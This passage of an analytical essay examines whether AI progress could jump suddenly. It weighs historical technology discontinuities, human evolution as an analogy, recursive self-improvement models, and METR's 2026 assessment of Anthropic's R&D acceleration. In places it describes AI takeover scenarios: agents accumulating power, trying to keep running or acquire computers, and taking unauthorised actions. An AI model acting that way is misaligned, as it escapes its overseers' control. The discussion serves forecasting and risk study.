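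Some of the bias instead makes the count of jumps too low, because many trends cover only part of a technology's history and omit jumps outside that period. The ten events are also less independent than they appear, since four of them come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

Large, robust jumps seem rarer when measured against time than against progress. Each trend averaged one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps made up 14% of the trends' total progress. Grace wrote that the results made her think jumps were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". The share of progress is probably the better guide for AI, because a field that advances quickly has more chances to jump each year. The thousand-year figure includes long stretches of ancient history in which almost nothing changed.

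Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes large jumps look small when progress is already fast. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every four months. A leap as large as the atomic bomb's, 11.25 doublings, would then equal less than four years of earlier progress, which is below even the ten-year threshold. To count as large, a jump would have to equal a hundred years of progress, or 300 doublings, which is a factor with 91 digits. A report that AI has had no hundred-year discontinuity on such a measure would therefore offer almost no reassurance. It would be more informative to report how many times better the new system is.

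### How smooth progress can produce a jump

Several of the ten events came from steady progress that mattered only once it crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved year by year after 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, took around 16 hours, already roughly four times as fast as the average speed of the fastest liner. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed the ocean in 1903 at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

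Missiles were an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it has to travel very fast to go very far. It needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, and the aircraft that held the record before 1957 flew at 288 knots. If missiles were going to cross the ocean before aircraft came close to that speed, a large jump was unavoidable. Grace points out that someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted it.

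These cases give some historical support to Yudkowsky's side because they resemble his example of a machine that barely works until its last part is in place. Smooth progress in AI's separate abilities would not rule out a jump in the number of whole jobs it can do. But the trends in speed and range were visible long before they crossed the threshold, which suggests looking for warning signs in the underlying trends.

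Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and that in 14 of those, one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Superconductors fit this pattern. Their record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

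Book production in western Europe grew faster after the invention of the printing press, but without a clear jump. It had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the invention it was doubling every 43. The data come at intervals of 50 or 100 years, too far apart to distinguish a sudden advance from noise. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis either. Inventions like these are evidence against both critics who infer small effects from smooth progress and believers who think large effects require a jump.

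### What the holders of these jumps gained

The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds. It ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it, and it then laid the second telegraph cable. Its place on the list is the least secure because ships had been growing faster and faster, and if one expects that acceleration to continue, the jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The Pyramid of Djoser began about a century of rapid building, after which nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for almost four thousand years. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away, but it was inaccurate, carried a small charge and served mainly to frighten Parisians.

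Only the nuclear bomb and the intercontinental missile gave their first owners a serious advantage over other great powers. Neither advantage lasted long. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it launched its own intercontinental missile in the same year that the Soviet Union launched the first.

The survey by Grace's own group is therefore consistent with one form of her 2009 claim but not another. Large jumps do happen, and some are enormous, so a forecaster who rules one out for AI because technology always improves gradually is wrong about the history. But none of the ten jumps gave one group lasting control over everyone else, partly because most improved a single thing that few people needed and partly because rivals caught up with the rest. None of the 38 trends measures a group's share of the world's wealth or its general ability to invent,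 so the survey contains no example of a jump in the kind of ability that Good thought would matter most.

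## Whether AI is better compared with a tool or with a more capable species

People who fear superhuman AI often compare it with the appearance of humans instead of with fire or the telegraph. A survey of technologies leaves out that event, although it is the best-known jump in the ability to invent. The two comparisons give very different forecasts, so anyone who uses one has to defend the choice. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in 2023.

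### Cowen's case for going ahead

In March 2023, Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. When printing and fossil fuels were new, people had little idea what would follow, and he thought the same was true of fire. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing.

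He concluded that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also distrusted long arguments about doom, because people who keep talking about an unfamiliar future grow more pessimistic. Destroying is easier than creating, and one word can describe a disaster, but it is hard to describe how a whole society would adapt. He still supported research on making AI do what people intend, and had funded some of it.

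Another part of his case does not depend on fire or printing. He argued that Americans had lived through an unusual period, with no radical technological change and with their country dominant abroad, and that this period was ending whatever they did about AI. If they refused to build AI, he thought, they might face the upheaval without its benefits, or with China in the lead, since he saw no prospect of an international agreement.

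Cowen is right to compare the risks of building AI with the risks of holding back. But someone who is agnostic about the long run can't say which are larger. Cowen also expected AI's good effects to outweigh the bad considerably, which is a long-run forecast.

### Alexander's reply

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accused Cowen of arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring that they didn't know what to expect.

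Alexander objected to listing a hundred things the aliens might do, such as trading, studying us, looking for converts or killing everyone, and giving each a 1% chance. He argued that such a list has no natural length and that its entries need not be equally likely. Adding another hundred harmless possibilities would halve the estimated danger without any new information about the ship. This is a good answer to Cowen's claim that every scenario is distant. Many different scenarios can end in extinction, and their chances add up even if each is small.

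Alexander is less convincing when he says that people should give a 50% chance to any statement they know nothing about. Suppose someone has no idea whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little. Giving each outcome a 50% chance would add up to 150%. Alexander did not use this rule for his own estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction. He said he had thought about the question a lot, but Cowen doubts that thinking about it helps.

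Alexander also considered a version of the argument based on past inventions. If there have been a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none killed humanity, the next one seems very unlikely to do so. He answered that about a dozen times a species has created a more intelligent successor, as *Australopithecus* did with *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* did with *Homo erectus*, and that each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. Laplace's rule gives about a 1% chance that the next invention will kill humanity, but a 13 in 14 chance, or 93%, that the next successor will wipe out its predecessor.

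Someone unsure which count applies could weight each by how likely it is to apply. If AI is nine times as likely to belong with the inventions as with the successor species, the combined risk is about 10%, nearly all of it from the chance that AI belongs with the successor species. Adding a thousand more harmless inventions to the record would lower the combined risk only to about 9%. The record of inventions is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone.

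Alexander offered his count to show how easily an opponent can answer one reference class with another, not as a serious estimate. He said the LessWrong community calls this "reference class tennis". He argued that anyone who relies on a base rate has to explain why it is better than the alternatives, and that Cowen had not done so. That criticism holds whether or not Alexander's count is right, though the count would be alarming if it were.

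### What happened to earlier human species

Only one human species is left, as Alexander's argument requires, but the fossils do not show a dozen takeovers. Fossils found near Lake Turkana in Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for hundreds of thousands of years. *Paranthropus*, small-brained human relatives with huge jaws, lived in Africa at the same time as early humans for more than a million years. On the Indonesian island of Flores, a human species with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's survived until roughly 50,000 years ago.

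*Homo erectus* lasted on Java until a little over 100,000 years ago, almost two million years after the species appeared. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so an extinction after almost twice that long is weak evidence that a more intelligent relative caused it.

Some of the predecessors may not have died out. When a population changes gradually, palaeontologists may give its earlier and later members different species names, even though no group wiped out another. A count of successions therefore depends partly on where they decide one species ends and the next begins.

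The Neanderthals are a better example for Alexander. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. But researchers still dispute how much of their disappearance was due to competition, a changing climate, small and inbred populations, or interbreeding with modern humans. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so it isn't clear that the species that survived was the more intelligent one.

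Several kinds of human vanished as modern humans spread, and the timing suggests our ancestors were at least partly responsible. However, the same expansion may have caused all these losses, which would make them closer to one case than to a dozen. After a single case, Laplace's rule gives a 2 in 3 chance that the next will end the same way. It gives 1 in 2 with no cases, so most of that figure comes from the rule rather than the fossils.

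Replacement still harms the species that loses, even after a long coexistence. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the case for alarm before criticising it, and that case includes a gradual route in which AI systems with bad goals slowly accumulate power and resources until they control the future. The fossil evidence weakens the claim that a cleverer species always and quickly replaces the other, but it doesn't show that people could stop a slow replacement once it had begun.

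### Brains and accumulated culture

Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees, which are still alive. In his published exchange with Christiano, he says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their effect on the world. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees'. They evolved in people who chipped hand axes, made water pouches and outwitted one another, yet people with such brains eventually built nuclear power stations.

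Natural selection works by adding a few genes at a time. From this, Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change. He acknowledges that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability, since natural selection had no such aim.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the comparison with a more capable species compelling but points out that it rests on a single example. Crows are much cleverer than pigeons but do not control what happens to pigeons. The essay suggests that humans differ in kind from all other animals, and that this difference matters more than simply being smarter. It leaves open whether superhuman AI would also differ in kind from humans, and finds no good reason to be 90% confident that it would.

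In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman uses the same history to argue against expecting superintelligence to bring superpowers. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He attributes these technologies to culture, since people's innate intelligence had apparently not increased. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, also describes the rise in human power as recent and gradual, and as a product of culture as much as biology.

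Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. They reached Australia by sea about 50,000 years ago, and by the end of the last ice age they lived on every continent except Antarctica. No other ape did anything similar. But he is right about the long delay. Our species is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so people with brains roughly as large as ours lived without farms for some 96% of that time.

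Experiments also support the cultural explanation. Psychologists gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from other people. If that is the main difference between the species, a person's power comes largely from what earlier generations worked out, and someone who grew up without that knowledge would not achieve much.

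The cultural explanation still depends on a biological difference, though. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read. Something in human brains makes accumulated culture possible, and it may have come from a small biological change that had a large effect.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses how this could happen in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for 10 people on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, it lasts for 20. The average is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct copy. The same formula gives the number of neutrons in Yudkowsky's uranium pile when it is below its threshold. A slightly better brain could therefore have preserved skills for much longer and let people build on them.

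One commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to learn than building a house, so fishing might become common long before house-building, and the number of skills in a group could rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive, but he thought accurate copying would matter more when one skill depends on another.

AI developers cannot repeat this step in the same way, because language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* similarly argues that human evolution is "a very bad reference class" for AI. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in an AI's abilities that its safety training does not keep up with. In human evolution, each brain started almost from scratch, learned for a lifetime and then died, while natural selection made one small adjustment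 per generation. Progress was bound to speed up sharply once people could pass on what they had learned. Developers do not train AI through this slow two-part process.

This is a strong objection to expecting the same jump for the same reason, but it doesn't rule out other jumps. For instance, if thousands of copies of an AI could permanently learn from one another's work, they might gain something that training on human writing doesn't provide.

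### What natural selection favoured

Christiano has a different reason for discounting the comparison with apes. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favoured that skill in them; they need to find food, mates and allies. Even a species that would benefit greatly from sharing knowledge might not evolve the ability, because selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others.

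Once conditions changed and these abilities became an advantage, they could improve quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system more useful than the last. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, even if its other features change abruptly.

Ngo tested this by asking why other animals lack a culture like ours. He put a 45% chance on the main reason being Christiano's, that selection did not favour the necessary skills. He put 40% on these skills being of little use without other humanlike abilities, and 15% on their being too complex to evolve first. If either of the last two explanations is right, developers could aim at usefulness all along and still see a sudden gain once the other abilities were in place.

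Even if Christiano is right about chimpanzees, developers may overlook simple improvements too. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, which researchers dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. Developers also train AI on tasks they can measure and hope that the skills carry over to other work. They are then selecting for a score, which may differ from usefulness just as a chimpanzee's success in its group differs from skill with technology. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

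In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the researcher Rohin Shah replied that Ngo had confused a difference in what is selected with a difference in skill. If Shah studied physics for years and then picked up abstract algebra quickly, his ability in algebra would jump, but only because he had not been trying to learn it before. He argued that even if developers were as clumsy as natural selection, progress in usefulness would be smooth as long as they kept judging systems by how useful they are.

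Yudkowsky's answer is harder to dismiss. He argues that whatever natural selection favoured, it produced humans, so a design with very broad abilities must lie fairly close to a chimpanzee's. Christiano's argument explains why evolution might have missed that design for a long time, but it doesn't show that developers will reach it through a series of designs, each only slightly more useful than the last.

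So far, companies have sold many AI systems that can do only parts of a person's job. This fits Christiano's view better than the view that every system before the last is about as useful as a chimpanzee, but it does not show that the remaining advances will be small.

### The two comparisons on the same features

AI does not fit wholly into either class, so it helps to compare particular features.

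| Feature | Fire and other tools | Humans among other apes | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | None | Individuals pursue their own | Some systems pursue goals that people set |
| Copying | People make or take another one | Birth and a long childhood | Fast, given enough computers |
| Sharing knowledge | Users teach one another | Easy among humans, very limited with other apes | Easy between copies, harder from AI to people |
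| Design | People make and control them | Other apes had no part in it | People build it, mostly by automatic training |

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups AI models with print and language, which transmit and organise what people already know. People and other animals, by contrast, act on a changing world and form new goals. The comparison with print and language suits a chatbot that summarises a document, but it is less apt for an AI agent that works alone for hours, and agents have already taken actions that nobody authorised.

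Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* argues that AI has no impulse to dominate, because that impulse comes from a survival instinct and AI did not evolve one. But an agent without that instinct might still try to keep running, or to get more computers, because this would help it finish a task. People likewise harm chimpanzees without needing an impulse to dominate them, when they clear forests because they want the land.

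AI can be copied faster than tools can be built or a species can reproduce, but somebody has to supply the machines and electricity it runs on, and could in principle withhold them. Other apes had no similar way to limit the number of humans.

According to Grace, other animals could not pick up what humans had learned, and AI might put people in the same position. An AI can read almost everything people publish, but people can learn from an AI only as fast as they can read and understand its work. Vinding objects that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have concepts such as physics and computation that they can use to understand any future intelligence. That is a real difference, but general understanding may not be enough, since a person can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose to it every time.

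The tool comparison fits best on design. Developers can test an AI, change its training or decide not to release it, and no ape could do anything like this to early humans. But Ngo points out that people choose only the overall method, while an automatic process sets the billions of numbers inside a neural network, and that nobody fully understands the result. Domestic animals may be a closer match here, since people shaped them by selection without designing their brains, although breeders have never had to control an animal more intelligent than they are.

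### Lessons from the nuclear comparison

Comparisons can be useful even when the two cases are very different. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics often reject such lessons because a bomb is a narrow weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz found that much of this research does not depend on the two being alike. Some writers adapt concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to AI. Others use the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered international control of a dangerous technology.

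The failed Baruch Plan of 1946 would have transferred control of nuclear materials and dangerous nuclear work from countries to an international body. One of the works Hatz reviewed says the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it believed the plan would lock in American dominance, and warns that rivals may see plans for AI the same way.

The differences between nuclear technology and AI can also show which part of nuclear control would fail for AI, and why. Inspectors can track uranium, so several writers propose tracking the chips used to train AI. But chips give off no radiation, and once a finished model leaks, other people can use it without repeating the training.

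None of these comparisons gives a probability for the risk from AI. Hatz notes that researchers have only one nuclear history to study, that they cannot rerun it with different decisions, and that the surviving records may be biased. The rise of humans also happened only once. The spread of fire to many groups can suggest that useful knowledge tends to leak, but a government cannot use it to estimate how many months an AI company's methods would stay secret.

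## Whether AI that improves AI differs from earlier technologies that fed their own growth

People have used technologies to make more of the same technology many times, whereas the rise of humans happened only once. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, based an argument on this in his November 2026 essay "Iron Makes Iron". It appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with a note that the views were his alone. Ball uses "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to produce more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for further railways, and programmers use software to write software. He uses "strong recursion" for cases where a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own.

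Ball considers weak recursion the historical norm and finds it hard to think of technologies without it. As far as he knows, strong recursion has never happened. He doesn't count people as an exception, because each generation passes on knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children. He sees ample evidence in Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures about their research that weak recursion is happening and growing quickly, but almost no evidence of strong recursion.

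If he is right, iron fed its own growth, which is the second premise of the runaway argument, yet that growth never ran away. This supports Grace's point that feedback is too common to prove much by itself. But people still had to choose where to mine and think of making steel, so the feedback loop could go no faster than they did.

Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and more danger from AI in fields such as cryptography and chemistry. He wants outside evaluators to work inside the largest AI companies, and laws that keep people in real control of AI development. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies rely on AI to monitor other AI systems and to do safety research. His employer would lose a great deal from such a ban, but that doesn't affect whether his historical point is correct.

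### How weak recursion could become strong

Many cases fall between Ball's two definitions. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic divided its own history into stages. Until 2023, its staff wrote code as people at any technology company did. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could edit entire files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the last stage, "closing the loop", in which agents build and train models. AI does a little more of the work at each stage, and none of the stages before the last is an obvious border between weak and strong.

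The effect on speed could still arrive late. Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long steps, done one after another, and AI can do some of them in almost no time. With 50 steps automated, the project takes half as long. With 90 automated, it goes ten times as fast, with 98, fifty times, and with 99, a hundred times. Automating the 99th step doubles the speed, just as automating the first 50 did. A company that handed its research over to AI at a steady rate could see most of the acceleration near the end. If the last steps are the ones AI is worst at, however, the company might wait a long time for that acceleration.

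Ball's test is who specifies the tasks. He suspects that human researchers mostly do, following goals that managers set. The test is reasonable, but it gets harder to apply as AI improves. If an AI proposes ten experiments and a tired researcher approves all ten, the researcher has formally made the decision, but the AI has done the planning. To tell whether people are really specifying the tasks, an outsider would need to know how often they reject the AI's proposals and whether they have good reasons when they do.

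Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic said its AI, Claude, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures.

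Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes him with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the figures cover six months, which is a short basis for a forecast like this, particularly if AI took over the easiest work first.

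### A model of research that feeds itself

Economists have a simple equation for whether such a loop speeds up or runs down. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given computer, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace, and if *a* is 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41%, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly good ideas run out. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the pace that the same effort can achieve.

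As long as people do the research, *R* depends on how many researchers a company hires, and *R* has to keep growing for the pace to hold steady. Iron is an example of this case, since better iron made smiths somewhat more productive, but *R* never came close to rising in proportion to *A*. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the quality of the software doubles the amount of research. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*a*−*b*). Growth speeds up if *a* is larger than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller.

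Suppose that the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(*b*−*a*) times as long as the one before.

| *a* − *b* | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | about 40 months |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | about 75 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. All the doublings together take no more than 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, so under the equation *A* becomes infinite in the fourth year. Since no real quantity can become infinite, something the equation leaves out must limit the growth before then, and the dispute is largely about how soon.

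### What the loop cannot make for itself

Besides ideas, AI researchers need computers for experiments, and software cannot build computers. Suppose that thinking and computing contribute equally to effort, so that *R* is proportional to the square root of each, and that the stock of computers stays fixed. Doubling *A* then raises *R* by only 41%. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, the loop grows at a constant rate, whereas it would explode if AI supplied all the effort. If thinking contributes less than half, growth slows down.

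Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which partly offsets this constraint. Whether it offsets enough depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in a large system. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used records of four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. They found that each could replace the other fairly well. But when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the same data implied that a company cannot make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

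Time is another limit. If *a* − *b* is 0.5, the 13th doubling takes less than six days, while training a large model takes weeks or months. An AI might find improvements that need no retraining, but nearly all of its later progress would have to come from them. Any given task presumably also requires some minimum amount of calculation, however good the software. As *A* approached that limit, *b* would rise and growth would slow. The limit would eventually end the explosion, but nobody knows whether that would happen after three doublings or thirty.

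Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that an economy's growth may depend less on what it does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that extrapolates from today's fastest-improving ability, though it doesn't identify which essential input will be hard to improve.

### Published estimates of the returns

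The history of computer chips gives a rough value for *b*. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about every two years, or some 21 times, while effort doubled about four times. The extra effort offset the growing difficulty and kept the pace steady, so *a*/*b* must have been about five.

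This result suggests that an explosion need not be ruled out by problems getting harder. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but *a* was still well above *b*. The equation implies that progress would have accelerated if chips had supplied all the effort of designing their successors. Ramez Naam had used the same industry to argue against an explosion in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). He treated a company such as Intel as an intelligence greater than any person's, which already used its own chips to design better ones without any runaway. The equation and Naam's observation can both be right, because engineers and factories, not chips, supplied most of Intel's effort. Intel is therefore a case of weak recursion and provides little evidence about strong recursion.

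Estimates for software are lower. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI got a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would mean the loop slows down. They got ratios above 1 for most other software they examined, including image recognition, but with wide margins of error. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

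A ratio just above 1 doesn't produce much of an explosion by itself. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about seven and a half years instead of ten.

The moment when AI takes over the research may matter more. Suppose the switch multiplies research effort by 32, because a company can run far more copies of its AI than it could hire people. With *a* at 0.6, the pace of progress immediately rises eightfold, and those ten doublings take 11 months. Even if ideas run out much faster, with *b* at 1.1, the software doubles six times in about two years before the pace falls back to one doubling a year. That is a fizzle by Yudkowsky's standard, but those six doublings would have taken six years at the original pace.

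### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, the evaluation group METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic, whose AI was helping to build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing the data.

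METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the team held this view.

The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. METR fitted one trend to the models before October 2025 and another to those after. The second was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These slopes depend on the date assigned to each model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR used the day most of Anthropic's employees could first use a model, so that models nobody outside the company had seen could go on the same line as released ones. Three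 of the unseen models had finished training between July and October.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been one step up, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The newer models make a lasting change more plausible. They are also why METR's figure exceeds the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

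The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, in which case part of the measured acceleration isn't real, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

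Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report another of METR's own doubts. The gains might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. Research is full of messy work, and an AI that gets twice as good at passing tests in a year may not get twice as good at deciding which test to run. Salvaggio raised the same objection to a closed loop.

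METR confidently ruled out one ordinary explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If so, and if the pace has doubled, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI then raises it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7, so even on METR's central figures, AI alone has not quite doubled the pace.

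METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no significant shortage of computing power, data or new methods. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times. Mowshowitz took the lack of observed bottlenecks as a sign that a simple extrapolation reaches full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. But a company that has no bottlenecks at twice its old pace can still hit one at ten times its old pace, as the example of a project with 100 steps suggests.

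### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published. METR could say that something had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

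Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so add to the risks METR was worried about.

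That defence is plausible, but it also suits a firm about to sell shares, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. Because of the redactions, a sceptic can't reanalyse all the data behind METR's conclusion. METR was well placed to judge, so its conclusion is stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, but weaker than data open to reanalysis.

McCandlish read the report as showing that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, which supports Ball's view. METR's interviewees likewise described people doing research with AI's help, with only early signs of AI working entirely alone.

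### Working faster and advancing faster

In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with an emoji, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result.

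People also use the time that AI saves to do things they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) tried to account for this in a May survey that asked separately about speed and about value, meaning how useful a worker's team or managers would find the work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write but now try far more ideas. The skipped ideas had presumably looked the least promising, so ten times as many experiments should yield less than ten times as many discoveries.

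The data on code are firmer. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, AI coding agents at least doubled a researcher's output in every model he tried. A common way to estimate the overall increase roughly is to raise each task's increase to the power of its share of the job, then multiply the results. If coding was a third of the job, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If it was a fifth, the result is about 1.5 times the output.

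Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agreed with him, and he said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. The assumption about quality is the weak part, because an AI that writes three lines of code where a person would write one produces three times as much code without doing any more research.

| What the figure measures | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day | 8 times | Anthropic |
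| Output of an Anthropic researcher, if code quality held | more than 2 times | Kwa |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity | about 12 times | METR's summary of staff polls |
| Pace of benchmark gains, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | METR |
| Pace of benchmark gains, all developers' models | 1.4 times | METR |

The gap between the rows leaves the exponent *a* almost unknown. If staff produced 12 times as much research and the pace only doubled, *a* would be about 0.28, ignoring any rise in difficulty, and growth would accelerate only if *b* were below that. If they produced three times as much and the pace doubled, *a* would be about 0.63. METR's headline result is compatible with both values, so it cannot show whether a fully automated loop would speed up.

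### What Anthropic disclosed and when

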